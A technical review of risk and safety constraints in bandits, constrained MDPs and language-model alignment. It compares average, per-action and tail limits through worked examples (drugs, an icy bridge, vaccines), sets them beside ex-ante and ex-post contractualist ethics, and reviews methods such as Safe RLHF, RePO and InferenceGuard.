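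The expected number of times RC-LCB plays an arm that is too risky grows only with log T. The algorithm can therefore still take unsafe actions, but it does so less and less often. The bound on these plays is proportional to 1/(δ²Δ²), where Δ is how far the arm's CVaR exceeds τ. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound 100 times larger for the same Δ, because only the worst 1 percent of observations then provide information about the tail. HPUCB's margin grows by only 41 percent for the same change, since it assumes a bound on the tail instead of estimating it.

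*Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for Gaussian CVaR Bandits* (Chang, Zhu and Tan, 2020) replaces RC-LCB's confidence bounds with random draws and reports lower regret in simulations. However, its formula for the CVaR of a normal loss multiplies the mean by (1 − δ)/δ, which is 19 at δ = 0.05. By the paper's own definition of CVaR, the factor should be 1, since adding a constant to every loss raises the CVaR by that constant. The algorithm uses the formula to decide which arms are within the limit, so its results do not carry over directly to a true CVaR constraint.

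Other papers use quantiles to judge the final choice or the regret, but do not require safety while the learner explores. According to *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), David and colleagues (2018) look for the arm with the highest mean reward among those that meet a VaR limit. Their method needs a number of samples within logarithmic factors of the minimum. In *Cumulative Distribution Regret Minimization with Max-Quantile Threshold in Multi-Armed Bandit* (2026), Cha, Lee and Yun consider semiconductor manufacturing, where a recipe's weakest products matter more than its average. Their regret measure adds up the excess share of defective products relative to the recipe with the best quantile.

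A CVaR limit can also apply to a whole run. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) keeps the average of the worst losses in a sequence close to or below a target as the run gets longer. With δ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, this is the average of the 1,000 largest losses. Reducing a loss that is already small does not lower this average, though it would lower the average over all rounds. Any single loss can still exceed the target.

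Ayala-Romero, Garcia-Saavedra and Costa-Perez (2024) train neural networks to estimate the distributions of reward and cost for continuous actions (*Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits*). They use quantile regression, which penalizes errors in one direction more than the other so that the network learns a chosen quantile (described in the 2023 version of the paper). This avoids assuming a value for κ, but the limit is then only as reliable as the network's estimate of the tail. In a test on a 5G mobile network, their method was the only one that consistently met the reliability target, and it used 8.5 percent more power.

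## Does the risk before or after the random draw matter?

Some harms either happen or do not. A patient has a serious reaction or has none, and a customer opts out of an app's notifications or keeps them. If the harm costs 1 and its absence costs 0, an action's mean cost is the probability that it causes harm, and

Σₐ πₜ(a)·c(a) = P(Cₜ = 1 given Hₜ).

The expected cost of a mixed policy is thus the probability of harm in that round, counting both the random draw of the action and what happens afterwards. The policy-level constraint limits a person's risk before the draw to at most τ. For τ below 1, the policy-level constraint is the same as the probabilistic outcome-level constraint with δ = τ, if the probability in the latter covers both the draw and the noise.

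### The view before the draw

Suppose τ = 0.1 and a clinic has three drugs.

| Drug | Mean reward | Probability of a serious reaction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Under the action-level constraint, the best choice is to give everyone drug C. The best mixed policy gives drug B one time in three and drug A otherwise. Both policies expose each patient to a 10 percent risk of a serious reaction, or about 100 reactions among 1,000 patients. The mixed policy has the higher expected reward, 0.667 instead of 0.6.

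The best case for the policy-level constraint is that a patient who compares the two policies before treatment has the same chance of a reaction under either, whether that chance comes from the random draw or from unpredictable biology. The stricter constraint, on each action taken, lowers the patient's expected benefit and prevents no reactions on average.

The argument also applies to the app company described by Pacchiano and colleagues, which wants to keep the share of customers who opt out below a threshold. That share depends on the average probability of opting out, so a separate limit on each type of notification would restrict the company without helping it meet that goal.

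### The view after the draw

Once the learner has drawn drug B for a patient, that patient's risk is 30 percent, three times the limit. A learner with accurate estimates of the means can detect this risk and still give drug A or C instead. Drug C also harms some patients, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

The before-draw argument has a further weakness when the same person receives the benefit and bears the harm. Suppose a patient values a treatment at its expected reward minus λ times the probability of a reaction. Drug A is worth 0.5 and drug B 1 − 0.3λ. The mixed policy is worth a weighted average of the two, which cannot exceed the larger one. A patient who prefers the lottery to drug A would therefore gain more from always getting drug B, while one who prefers drug A to drug B would do better with drug A than with the lottery.

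The lottery is at most a compromise between the patient's interests and the limit. Anyone who defends the lottery needs a separate reason for the limit, and a reason strong enough to deny drug B to everyone may also count against giving it to a third of patients.

### Acceptable on average, or whatever the draw?

*Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020) formalizes both positions for a system that recommends options to people who arrive one at a time, such as a navigation app that suggests routes. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to act in a client's interest. Each option, or arm, has a fixed reward Xₐ, which the system discovers the first time someone tries that arm. Until then, the system knows only the reward's distribution. Arm 1 has the highest mean, so it is the default people would choose without advice.

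The constraint is a floor on reward instead of a ceiling on cost. A system is *ex-ante individually rational* if, for every person and every history h,

Σₐ π(a)·E[Xₐ given h] ≥ E[X₁ given h].

It is *ex-post individually rational* if

E[Xₐ given h] ≥ E[X₁ given h] for every arm a with π(a) > 0.

The ex-ante rule corresponds to the policy-level constraint and the ex-post rule to the action-level constraint. "Ex post" here means after the draw but before the reward is known, so an arm that satisfies the ex-post rule can still yield a low reward.

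In an example from the paper, the rewards of arms 1, 2 and 3 are whole numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 30, 0 to 20 and 0 to 10. Their means are 15, 10 and 5. The first person gets arm 1, and its reward determines what the system can try next.

| Reward of arm 1 | Ex-ante rule | Ex-post rule |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | No other arm | No other arm |
| 6 to 10 | Arm 2, and arm 3 only as part of a mixture | Arm 2 only |
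| 5 or less | Both arms | Both arms |

If arm 1's reward is 8, the ex-ante rule permits playing arm 2 with probability 0.6 and arm 3 with probability 0.4, because the expected reward is 0.6·10 + 0.4·5 = 8. Arm 2's expected surplus offsets arm 3's expected shortfall, much as the safe arm's low cost leaves room for exploration in OPB.

The order matters because the surplus exists only while arm 2 is untried or after it has proved better than arm 1. If the system starts with arm 2 alone, there is a 43 percent chance that arm 2's reward is 8 or less, and the system can then never try arm 3. Starting with the mixture reduces the chance of ruling out arm 3 to 26 percent. If arm 2's reward turns out to be 9, the system can keep playing it, mixing in arm 3 with probability 1/4, until the draw selects arm 3.

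The algorithm plans these mixtures in advance, and each mixture needs at most two arms. For n people, K arms and a maximum reward of H, its average reward is within order KH²/n of the best that any ex-ante rational system can achieve.

The stricter ex-post rule can reduce rewards far more than in this example. Bahar and colleagues construct a problem in which arm 1's reward is usually 1 and occasionally H, and arm 2's is always 2. There are also many risky arms. Each has reward H with probability just under 1/H and otherwise 0, so its mean is just under 1. When arm 1's reward is 1, the ex-post rule excludes every risky arm because its mean is slightly too low. The ex-ante rule lets the system mix risky arms with arm 2 and eventually find any that has reward H. With H = 100 and 100 risky arms, the long-run average reward per person is about 64 under the ex-ante rule and 3 under the ex-post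 rule.

The stricter rule does not reduce the reward, however, if all the arms other than arm 1 have the same mean. If arm 1's reward is at or below that mean, both rules permit every arm. Otherwise, both permit only arm 1. When the rewards are also uniform over the same range and arm 1's mean is only slightly higher than the others', both rules achieve at least about seven eighths of the reward possible without a constraint.

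The paper also considers a full fiduciary duty, which requires the system to always choose the arm that looks best for the current person. This allows very little exploration, but the paper accepts that a weaker guarantee may not be an option in banking or health care. The case for randomizing is therefore weakest in health care, even by the standards of researchers who favor it elsewhere.

### A separate limit for each person

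Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, argue that a limit must hold in every round because each round serves a different person. In their model, a safe arm always has reward 0, and every mixture of arms the system uses must have an expected reward of at least 0. This guarantee has no failure probability, but it concerns expected rewards given the system's information, and the model assumes that the system knows the reward distributions. If the distributions it uses are wrong, a mixture can satisfy the constraint and still have a negative true mean.

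One of their examples has four arms with normally distributed rewards with means 2, 1, −1 and −2. A permissible first mixture plays the arm with mean 2 one third of the time and the arm with mean −1 otherwise, for an expected reward of zero. The first person thus has a two-in-three chance of getting an arm with a lower expected reward than the safe one.

Bahar and colleagues call this a compromise, because banning such arms would prevent the system from ever learning about them. They also describe the constraint as perhaps the strictest that still allows learning, but the ex-post rule in *Fiduciary Bandits* is stricter and allows learning about any arm that looks acceptable in advance.

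A separate limit for each person still leaves open whether one possible draw can offset another possible draw for the same person.

The clinical-trial argument has the same gap. Chen and colleagues point out that it does no good to alternate between useless placebos and harmful doses. Strict alternation gives the second patient no chance of getting the placebo, whereas a lottery gives every patient the same prospects. A mixed policy is therefore safe for each patient before the draw, not just "in aggregate", as Chen and colleagues describe it. To reject the lottery, they also need the premise that the risk after the draw counts, which is plausible for a doctor who sees the draw and has a safer drug available.

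Pacchiano and colleagues call strict constraints "overly conservative" and appeal to higher total reward, but a higher total does not show that each person who bears the risk also benefits. Their examples of cost range from lost watch time to the side effects of drugs, and a trade-off that is acceptable for watch time may not be acceptable for side effects.

### Vaccines and hostages

Philosophers have a similar dispute about policies that impose risks on many people. Contractualists hold that an act is right if it is justifiable to each person, so many small benefits cannot outweigh one person's much stronger complaint. But they disagree about when to measure a complaint. On the *ex ante* view, the strength of a complaint is the possible harm multiplied by its probability beforehand. On the *ex post* view, it depends on the harm people actually suffer, so this view is closer to an outcome-level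 constraint than to the ex-post rule in *Fiduciary Bandits*.

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) discusses a case devised by the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves them all but paralyzes one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 whose names are known.

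If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for each child. Frick therefore prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. He reasons that, whatever happens, the decision-maker can tell each child that the choice was in that child's interest. The ex post view favors vaccine 1, because some child will almost certainly die under vaccine 2.

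A mixed policy resembles vaccine 2 before the draw but is closer to vaccine 3 afterward, because by then it is known who will get the unsafe action.

Rüger rejects the ex ante view with an example about 26 hostages. A villain will either kill the one hostage behind ordinary glass or permanently disfigure the 25 behind thick glass. Disfigurement reduces the value of a hostage's life from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see who is behind the ordinary glass, contractualists save that person. If no one can see who it is, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being that person. Each hostage's expected value is then 9.62 if the villain is allowed to kill the one and 9.52 if he disfigures the 25. The ex ante view therefore permits the killing, although only what people can see has changed.

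Francis objects to both views. He thinks the ex ante view gives too much priority to identified victims, while the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons. He argues that it is sometimes right to protect many people from a small risk of serious harm instead of protecting a few from certain harm.

### Who knows the draw?

The learner always needs a record of the action it drew so that it can match the result to that action, but the person affected may not know the outcome of the draw. In a version of the *Fiduciary Bandits* algorithm for people who are free to refuse, the system divides the rounds into blocks and explores with one randomly chosen person in each. Someone recommended arm 3 cannot tell whether it has already proved good or whether they are testing it. Following the recommendation is their best choice given what they know, even when arm 1 has a higher expected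 reward given the system's data.

*Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* criticizes methods that rely on such ignorance, especially where a system may be liable for its actions. But its own guarantee covers only the mixture, so a person who learns that the draw selected the arm with mean −1 has good reason to ask for the safe arm.

Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If a clinic uses a fixed mixed policy, the seed may determine the list of patients who will get drug B before any patient arrives. The risk to a patient on that list is 10 percent for anyone who hasn't read it and 30 percent for anyone who has. In Frick's account, probability is relative to the available evidence, so a hidden list is as good as a fresh draw. If Rüger is right that hiding the facts makes no moral difference, the clinic cannot defend the lottery by hiding the list.

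Whether patients' places in the queue are known can also change which method looks safer before the draw. In the running example, the doubly optimistic learner of Chen and colleagues harms 5 of 10,000 patients, compared with about 1,000 under the best mixed policy. But those 5 places are fixed in advance, so if patients' places are known, the strongest complaint before the draw is against the doubly optimistic learner. If patients arrive in a random order that nobody knows, each one's risk under that learner is only 0.05 percent, so it is safer before the draw as well as after.

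Frick recognizes this kind of problem. In one case Rüger discusses, the ex ante view favors saving one trapped miner over safety work expected to save 20 of 1,000 others. Frick concedes that the view goes too far there and that other moral principles must supplement it.

### Can anyone make good the harm?

In the running example, each play of arm 2 instead of arm 1 adds 0.5 to the reward and causes a harm of cost 1. Suppose a company collects the reward and a customer bears the harm. If 0.5 or less is enough to compensate a customer for the harm, the company can compensate every affected customer and be no worse off. Such a low amount is plausible for an annoying notification, and paying it answers much of the after-draw objection. Without compensation, the before-draw argument also fails, because the customer bears a 10 percent risk and gets no benefit.

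No payment can compensate a patient for dying, so the lottery can be defended only by appeal to the patient's prospects before the draw. The after-draw objection is strongest in such cases.

Whether the same person returns also matters. Good and bad draws tend to average out for someone who uses an app every day, but irreversible harms accumulate even if every round meets the limit.

### Do people share a draw?

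Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients at once and gives arm 2, which harms every patient who receives it, with probability 0.1. With a separate draw for each patient, the clinic harms about 100 of them. With a single draw for the whole group, it harms nobody with probability 90 percent and all 1,000 with probability 10 percent. Before the draw, each patient's risk is the same in both cases, so a limit on that risk does not distinguish between the two methods. A rule that minimized the chance of harming anyone would favor the single draw, even though it could harm every patient.

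If patients arrive one at a time, the policy-level constraint rules out a shared draw, because the first patient's treatment reveals the result. If it was arm 2, the next patient's expected cost is 1. A fixed quota of exactly 100 patients in 1,000 also breaks the limit, because if only 99 of the first 999 patients have received arm 2, the last is certain to get it. The learner must therefore make a new draw each round, with an expected cost of at most τ given everything that has happened so far.

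The action-level constraint prevents a shared draw of an unsafe arm, but a safe arm can also harm many people at once. Suppose drug C causes reactions only when a batch is contaminated, and one batch in ten is. Its mean cost is still 0.1, so it counts as safe, but a clinic that treats 1,000 patients from one batch harms either all of them or none.

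## What changes when a round is an episode or a language model's answer?

In a Markov decision process, unlike in a bandit, an action also affects the state, the situation that the learner faces at the next step. An episode is a run of H steps, after which the process starts again. A constrained Markov decision process gives every step a cost as well as a reward. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use the standard limit, which applies to the expected total cost of an episode:

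E[ Σₕ c(Sₕ, Aₕ) ] ≤ τ,

where Sₕ and Aₕ are the state and action at step h. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step.

The expectation averages over the starting state, the policy's random draws and the random transitions between states. Since the limit applies to a sum, a low-cost step can also offset a high-cost one.

### One path can cost twenty times the limit

Suppose a delivery vehicle makes one trip per episode, each trip has 11 steps, and τ = 0.5. At step 1 the vehicle takes either a bridge or a longer road, which earns less reward but never has a cost. The bridge is icy one time in ten, and the vehicle then gets stuck, with a cost of 1 in each of the remaining 10 steps. Otherwise the bridge has no cost. The best policy takes the bridge half the time.

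| What has happened so far | Expected total cost of the episode |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The policy has drawn the bridge | 1 |
| The vehicle is stuck on the ice | 10 |

The policy meets the limit on expected cost in every episode, but the vehicle gets stuck in about 50 of every 1,000 episodes. Banning randomization would not always prevent this. If τ were 1, a policy that always took the bridge would meet the limit, but one episode in ten would cost 10.

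Some methods limit the tail of the episode's cost instead of its mean. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) includes a limit on CVaR, the average cost over a chosen share of the worst episodes. If that share is 10 percent and the limit is still 0.5, the vehicle can take the bridge in at most 5 percent of episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that the method's benchmark tables report mean cost per episode, which does not show how well the method controls the tail.

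### Zero violation in every episode

Liu and colleagues' first algorithm, OptPess-LP, applies the policy-level constraint to whole episodes. Like OPB, it uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost. The learner knows a safe policy with expected cost c₀ < τ, but has to estimate the transition probabilities. It uses the safe policy until its pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below (τ + c₀)/2. After that, it solves a linear program in each episode to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is at most τ.

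With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy has an expected cost of at most τ, which is what "zero violation" means in the paper's title. A learner with zero violation could therefore keep taking the bridge in half of all episodes. For K episodes, S states and A actions, the regret is of order H³√(S³AK)/(τ − c₀), apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with K.

A second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for a learner that knows an expected cost of c₀ is possible but does not know a policy that achieves it. The total violation,

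max{ Σₖ (expected cost of policy k − τ), 0 },

stays below a constant, however many episodes there are. Episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, as in Sarkar and Sinha's first result. The algorithm achieves the bound by tightening the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly like 1/√k, which makes up for early violations.

Pacchiano and colleagues say that this work and several other algorithms keep the expected cost below the threshold in every round. But in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, some of those other algorithms have total violations of order √K.

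### Limits at every step

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) studies two constraints. Its algorithm SLUCB-QVI constrains each action taken, requiring c(Sₕ, Aₕ) ≤ τ at every step. The algorithm needs a known safe action in every state and, like LC-LUCB, a star-convex set of actions. The other algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, draws its action from a mixed policy, limits only that policy's expected cost at each step, and does not need star-convexity. Pacchiano and colleagues describe the paper as limiting the action taken in every visited state, which is correct only for SLUCB-QVI.

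When only expected cost is constrained, the chance of taking a high-cost action can grow with the length of the episode. With τ = 0.1 and 10 steps, RSLUCB-QVI may draw an action of cost 1 with probability 0.1 at every step, so the chance of at least one such action per episode can be 65 percent. SLUCB-QVI never takes one as long as its confidence bounds hold.

Both algorithms have regret of order κ√(d³H³T), where T is the total number of steps, κ = 1 + 2H/(τ − c₀), and τ − c₀ is the smallest safety gap in any state. The factor κ has 2H where Pacchiano and colleagues' 2020 proof has 2, because a poor action can now reduce the reward of all the remaining steps.

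In simulations with 10,000 three-step episodes, SLUCB-QVI never violated the constraint. The comparison algorithm, which subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward instead of enforcing a limit, did violate it. Raising the multiple reduced both the violations and the reward.

Neither algorithm can handle the icy bridge. Taking the bridge has no cost at step 1, so a test of only that step allows it, but a vehicle that gets stuck there has no safe action. Amani and colleagues rule out such states by assuming that every state has a safe action.

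Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, allow unsafe states and limit the mean cost of every transition between states. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and permits an action only if every state that could follow it appears safe. It therefore excludes the bridge if there is any chance of ice.

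The learner must know from the start which states can follow each action, though not how likely they are. For example, it might never try the best route if it wrongly believed that a bridge on that route could be icy, and it would get stuck if it did not know about real ice. It must also know one safe set of paths from the first step to the last. The regret is of order d^(3/2)·H³√K/Δ_c, where Δ_c plays much the same role in the bounds as the safety gap does in a bandit. No algorithm can avoid a regret term of order H/Δ_c².

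An almost-sure limit applies to the total cost of every path that has a positive probability. The table compares it with the other limits.

| What the limit applies to | What can offset a high cost | May the vehicle take the bridge when τ = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an episode | Other draws, transitions and steps | Yes, half the time |
| Expected cost of the mixed policy at each step | Other possible draws at that step | The model excludes stuck states |
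| Mean cost of each action | Only noise in that action's cost | The model excludes stuck states |
| Mean cost of each transition | Only noise in that transition's cost | No |
| Total cost of every path | Low-cost steps on the same path | No |

### Averaging over prompts

A language model is a randomized policy. For each prompt, it gives every possible answer a probability and draws one answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust these probabilities to raise the score from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of answers. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a cost model trained on people's judgments of harm. It requires

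E[ C(x, y) ] ≤ 0,

where C is the cost model's score, x is a prompt from the training data and y is an answer drawn by the language model.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the cost model in which an answer with score C has an estimated probability of e^C/(1 + e^C) that a person would label it unsafe. An answer counts as safe if C ≤ 0, which means this probability is at most 50 percent.

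Peng and colleagues give an example with two prompts, in which the first answer scores −10 and the second scores 5. The average is −2.5, so the language model meets the limit, although the cost model gives the second answer a 99 percent probability of being unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

The scale of the scores makes the problem worse. A single answer with a score of −2.5 would have a 7.6 percent probability of being unsafe, but the average probability for the two answers is almost 50 percent. One very low score can offset several high ones, so a limit on the average score, unlike a limit on the average of costs that are 0 or 1, does not limit the probability of harm.

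This example doesn't require randomization, because the language model could give the same two answers every time. For two equally common prompts, the table separates averaging over prompts from randomizing on a single prompt.

| Language model | Score on prompt 1 | Score on prompt 2 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always −10 | Always 5 | −2.5 |
| B | −10 or 5, equally likely | −10 or 5, equally likely | −2.5 |
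| C | Always −1 | Always −1 | −1 |

Safe RLHF's limit permits all three. The policy-level constraint in a contextual bandit applies to each case separately, so it would exclude A but permit B. A limit on every answer would permit only C.

A user who sends prompt 2 gets an unsafe answer every time from A and half the time from B. A also exceeds the limit of zero on average if users send prompt 2 more than two thirds of the time, while B's average stays the same whatever the mix of prompts.

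Researchers still use the limit on average cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard objective for its language-model experiment. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies it without retraining the model. The method uses a small set of prompts to set a single weight on cost, then subtracts the weighted cost from the reward when choosing among sampled answers. Because the weight is the same for every prompt, this method also controls only an average of the cost model's scores.

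### A limit on every answer

Peng and colleagues replace C with max(C, 0), so that safe answers no longer offset unsafe ones. The average of max(C, 0) is zero only if the language model has no chance of giving an answer with C above zero. This constraint covers every possible answer to every prompt, so it is stricter than a limit on each prompt's average, although they describe it as a constraint on every prompt.

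Their algorithm, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), divides each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness only, and adds a penalty for cost on the unsafe ones. The penalty's weight rises, up to a cap, as long as violations continue. The table shows their main results.

| Starting model | Training method | Average cost score | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
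|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF kept the average score well below zero, but 23 percent of the answers scored above zero. Peng and colleagues also started with a model whose average score already met the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training it with a limit on the average score did not make it safer, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

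RePO did not reach its target, since 4 to 9 percent of its answers still scored above zero. The target also limits the cost model's score rather than actual harm, and the same cost model was used both to train and to grade the language models. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe, but it judged mostly different prompts, so the two columns are not directly comparable. RePO still beat Safe RLHF by more than 20 percentage points on GPT-4's ratings, which suggests that its advantage does not come only from fitting the cost model.

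*Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies a separate limit to each example in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers. In the paper's safety test, the trained model had a 99.8 percent refusal rate, and 96.6 percent of its answers were harmless. But its general answers won only 45 percent of comparisons with the original model's. Average limits also raised the probability of refusing unsafe prompts, but that probability varied more from prompt to prompt than with separate limits. These limits apply to the probability the model gives to a prescribed refusal, not to actual harm or a cost model's score.

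### More confidence in the same average

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different weakness of Safe RLHF, the error in estimating average harmfulness from limited data. Its algorithm, HC-RLHF, trains a language model on one part of the data and uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's expected harmfulness. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm can return "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

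According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), such methods guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ that the deployed policy meets its constraints. This δ accounts for estimation error, and the constraint in HC-RLHF is still an average of learned scores over prompts and answers. Model A's true average is −2.5, so with enough data it would pass for any δ above zero.

### Limits on the tail and on the share of failures

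Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare a language model's whole distribution of cost scores with that of a reference model. Let Q(q) be the q-quantile of the scores, so that Q(0.9) is the score exceeded by the worst tenth of answers. Their method, RAD, requires

∫ w(q)·max( Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ,

where the weights w determine which quantiles matter. Putting all the weight on the highest quantiles focuses the constraint on the tail, as CVaR does.

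The formula counts improvements but does not subtract deteriorations. Suppose the reference model's answers all score 0, while the new model's score −20 in 90 percent of cases and 5 in the rest. With equal weights the integral is 18, so the new model meets the threshold of κ = 10 used in the experiments, even though the worst tenth of answers has become worse. With all the weight on that tenth, the integral is 0 and the new model fails. Chittepu and colleagues guarantee an improvement of κ in the chosen risk measure only if no weighted quantile gets worse. They report that deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training.

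In tests on a model with three billion parameters, the cost model rated 97 percent of answers safe with the CVaR weights, 93 percent with Safe RLHF and 92 percent with equal weights, so the gain depended on the choice of weights. GPT-4o-mini compared answers to adversarial prompts from the HarmBench test and rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6 percent of cases and more harmful in 24.9 percent. These figures varied by about 7 points between training runs, so they are weak evidence of a difference.

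RAD pools the scores from all prompts, so it cannot distinguish model A from model B, whatever the weights. Half of each model's answers score −10 and half score 5, which makes the pooled distributions identical.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that maximizes the reward model's average score over the lowest-scoring share of answers. The method sets no limit on cost.

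Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit how often fine-tuning makes a model less safe. They start with a fixed list of prompts, each paired with a safe answer. For each pair, they measure how much fine-tuning increases the model's loss on the safe answer. The loss increases as the model becomes less likely to give that answer. They allow an increase above 0.1 on at most 5 percent of the pairs.

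Counting violations gives no gradient to train on, so they replace the count with an upper bound. With their settings, this bound reduces to a limit of 0.005 on the average of max(Z, 0). Markov's inequality then gives

P(Z > 0.1) ≤ 0.005/0.1 = 5 percent.

The algorithm still limits an average, but improvements on some prompts cannot offset failures on others, and the threshold is low enough to control how often failures occur. Training uses small random batches, and the resulting noise can push the average over the limit.

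In the main tests, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples contained harmful answers. A classifier rated 35 percent of Qwen-3.5-4B's answers to harmful test prompts as harmful before the model was fine-tuned on a sentiment task. Afterward, the share was 34 percent with the constraint and 55 percent without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 79 percent before fine-tuning and 78 percent after fine-tuning with the constraint. The method preserves the starting model's level of safety, even if that level is poor. The constraint limits the loss on stored answers, and Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that future work apply it to scores of the model's own answers.

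### A budget for a single answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat writing an answer as an episode in which each token, a word or part of a word, is a step. They require the answer's total cost to stay within a budget with probability 1, not just on average over prompts and draws.

InferenceGuard adds the remaining budget to the state and gives an infinite penalty once the budget runs out. Any policy with a positive chance of exceeding the budget then has an infinite expected penalty, so if the best policy's expected penalty is finite, that policy stays within the budget with probability 1. The proof assumes that costs are never negative, which means later text cannot restore budget that earlier text has used.

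The theorem applies to an exact solution, which the working program only approximates. The program uses a large finite penalty, samples several continuations of a partial answer and keeps the most promising. If the cost model can score only complete answers, a trained predictor estimates whether each continuation will end within the budget.

With a budget of 10, 91.04 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers stayed within the limit, as did 100 percent of answers from Beaver-7B, which had already had safety training. Dai and colleagues' learned cost model scored the answers, so even the 100 percent result covers only estimated costs on one set of test prompts. Ji and colleagues have not yet established whether their guarantee extends to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.
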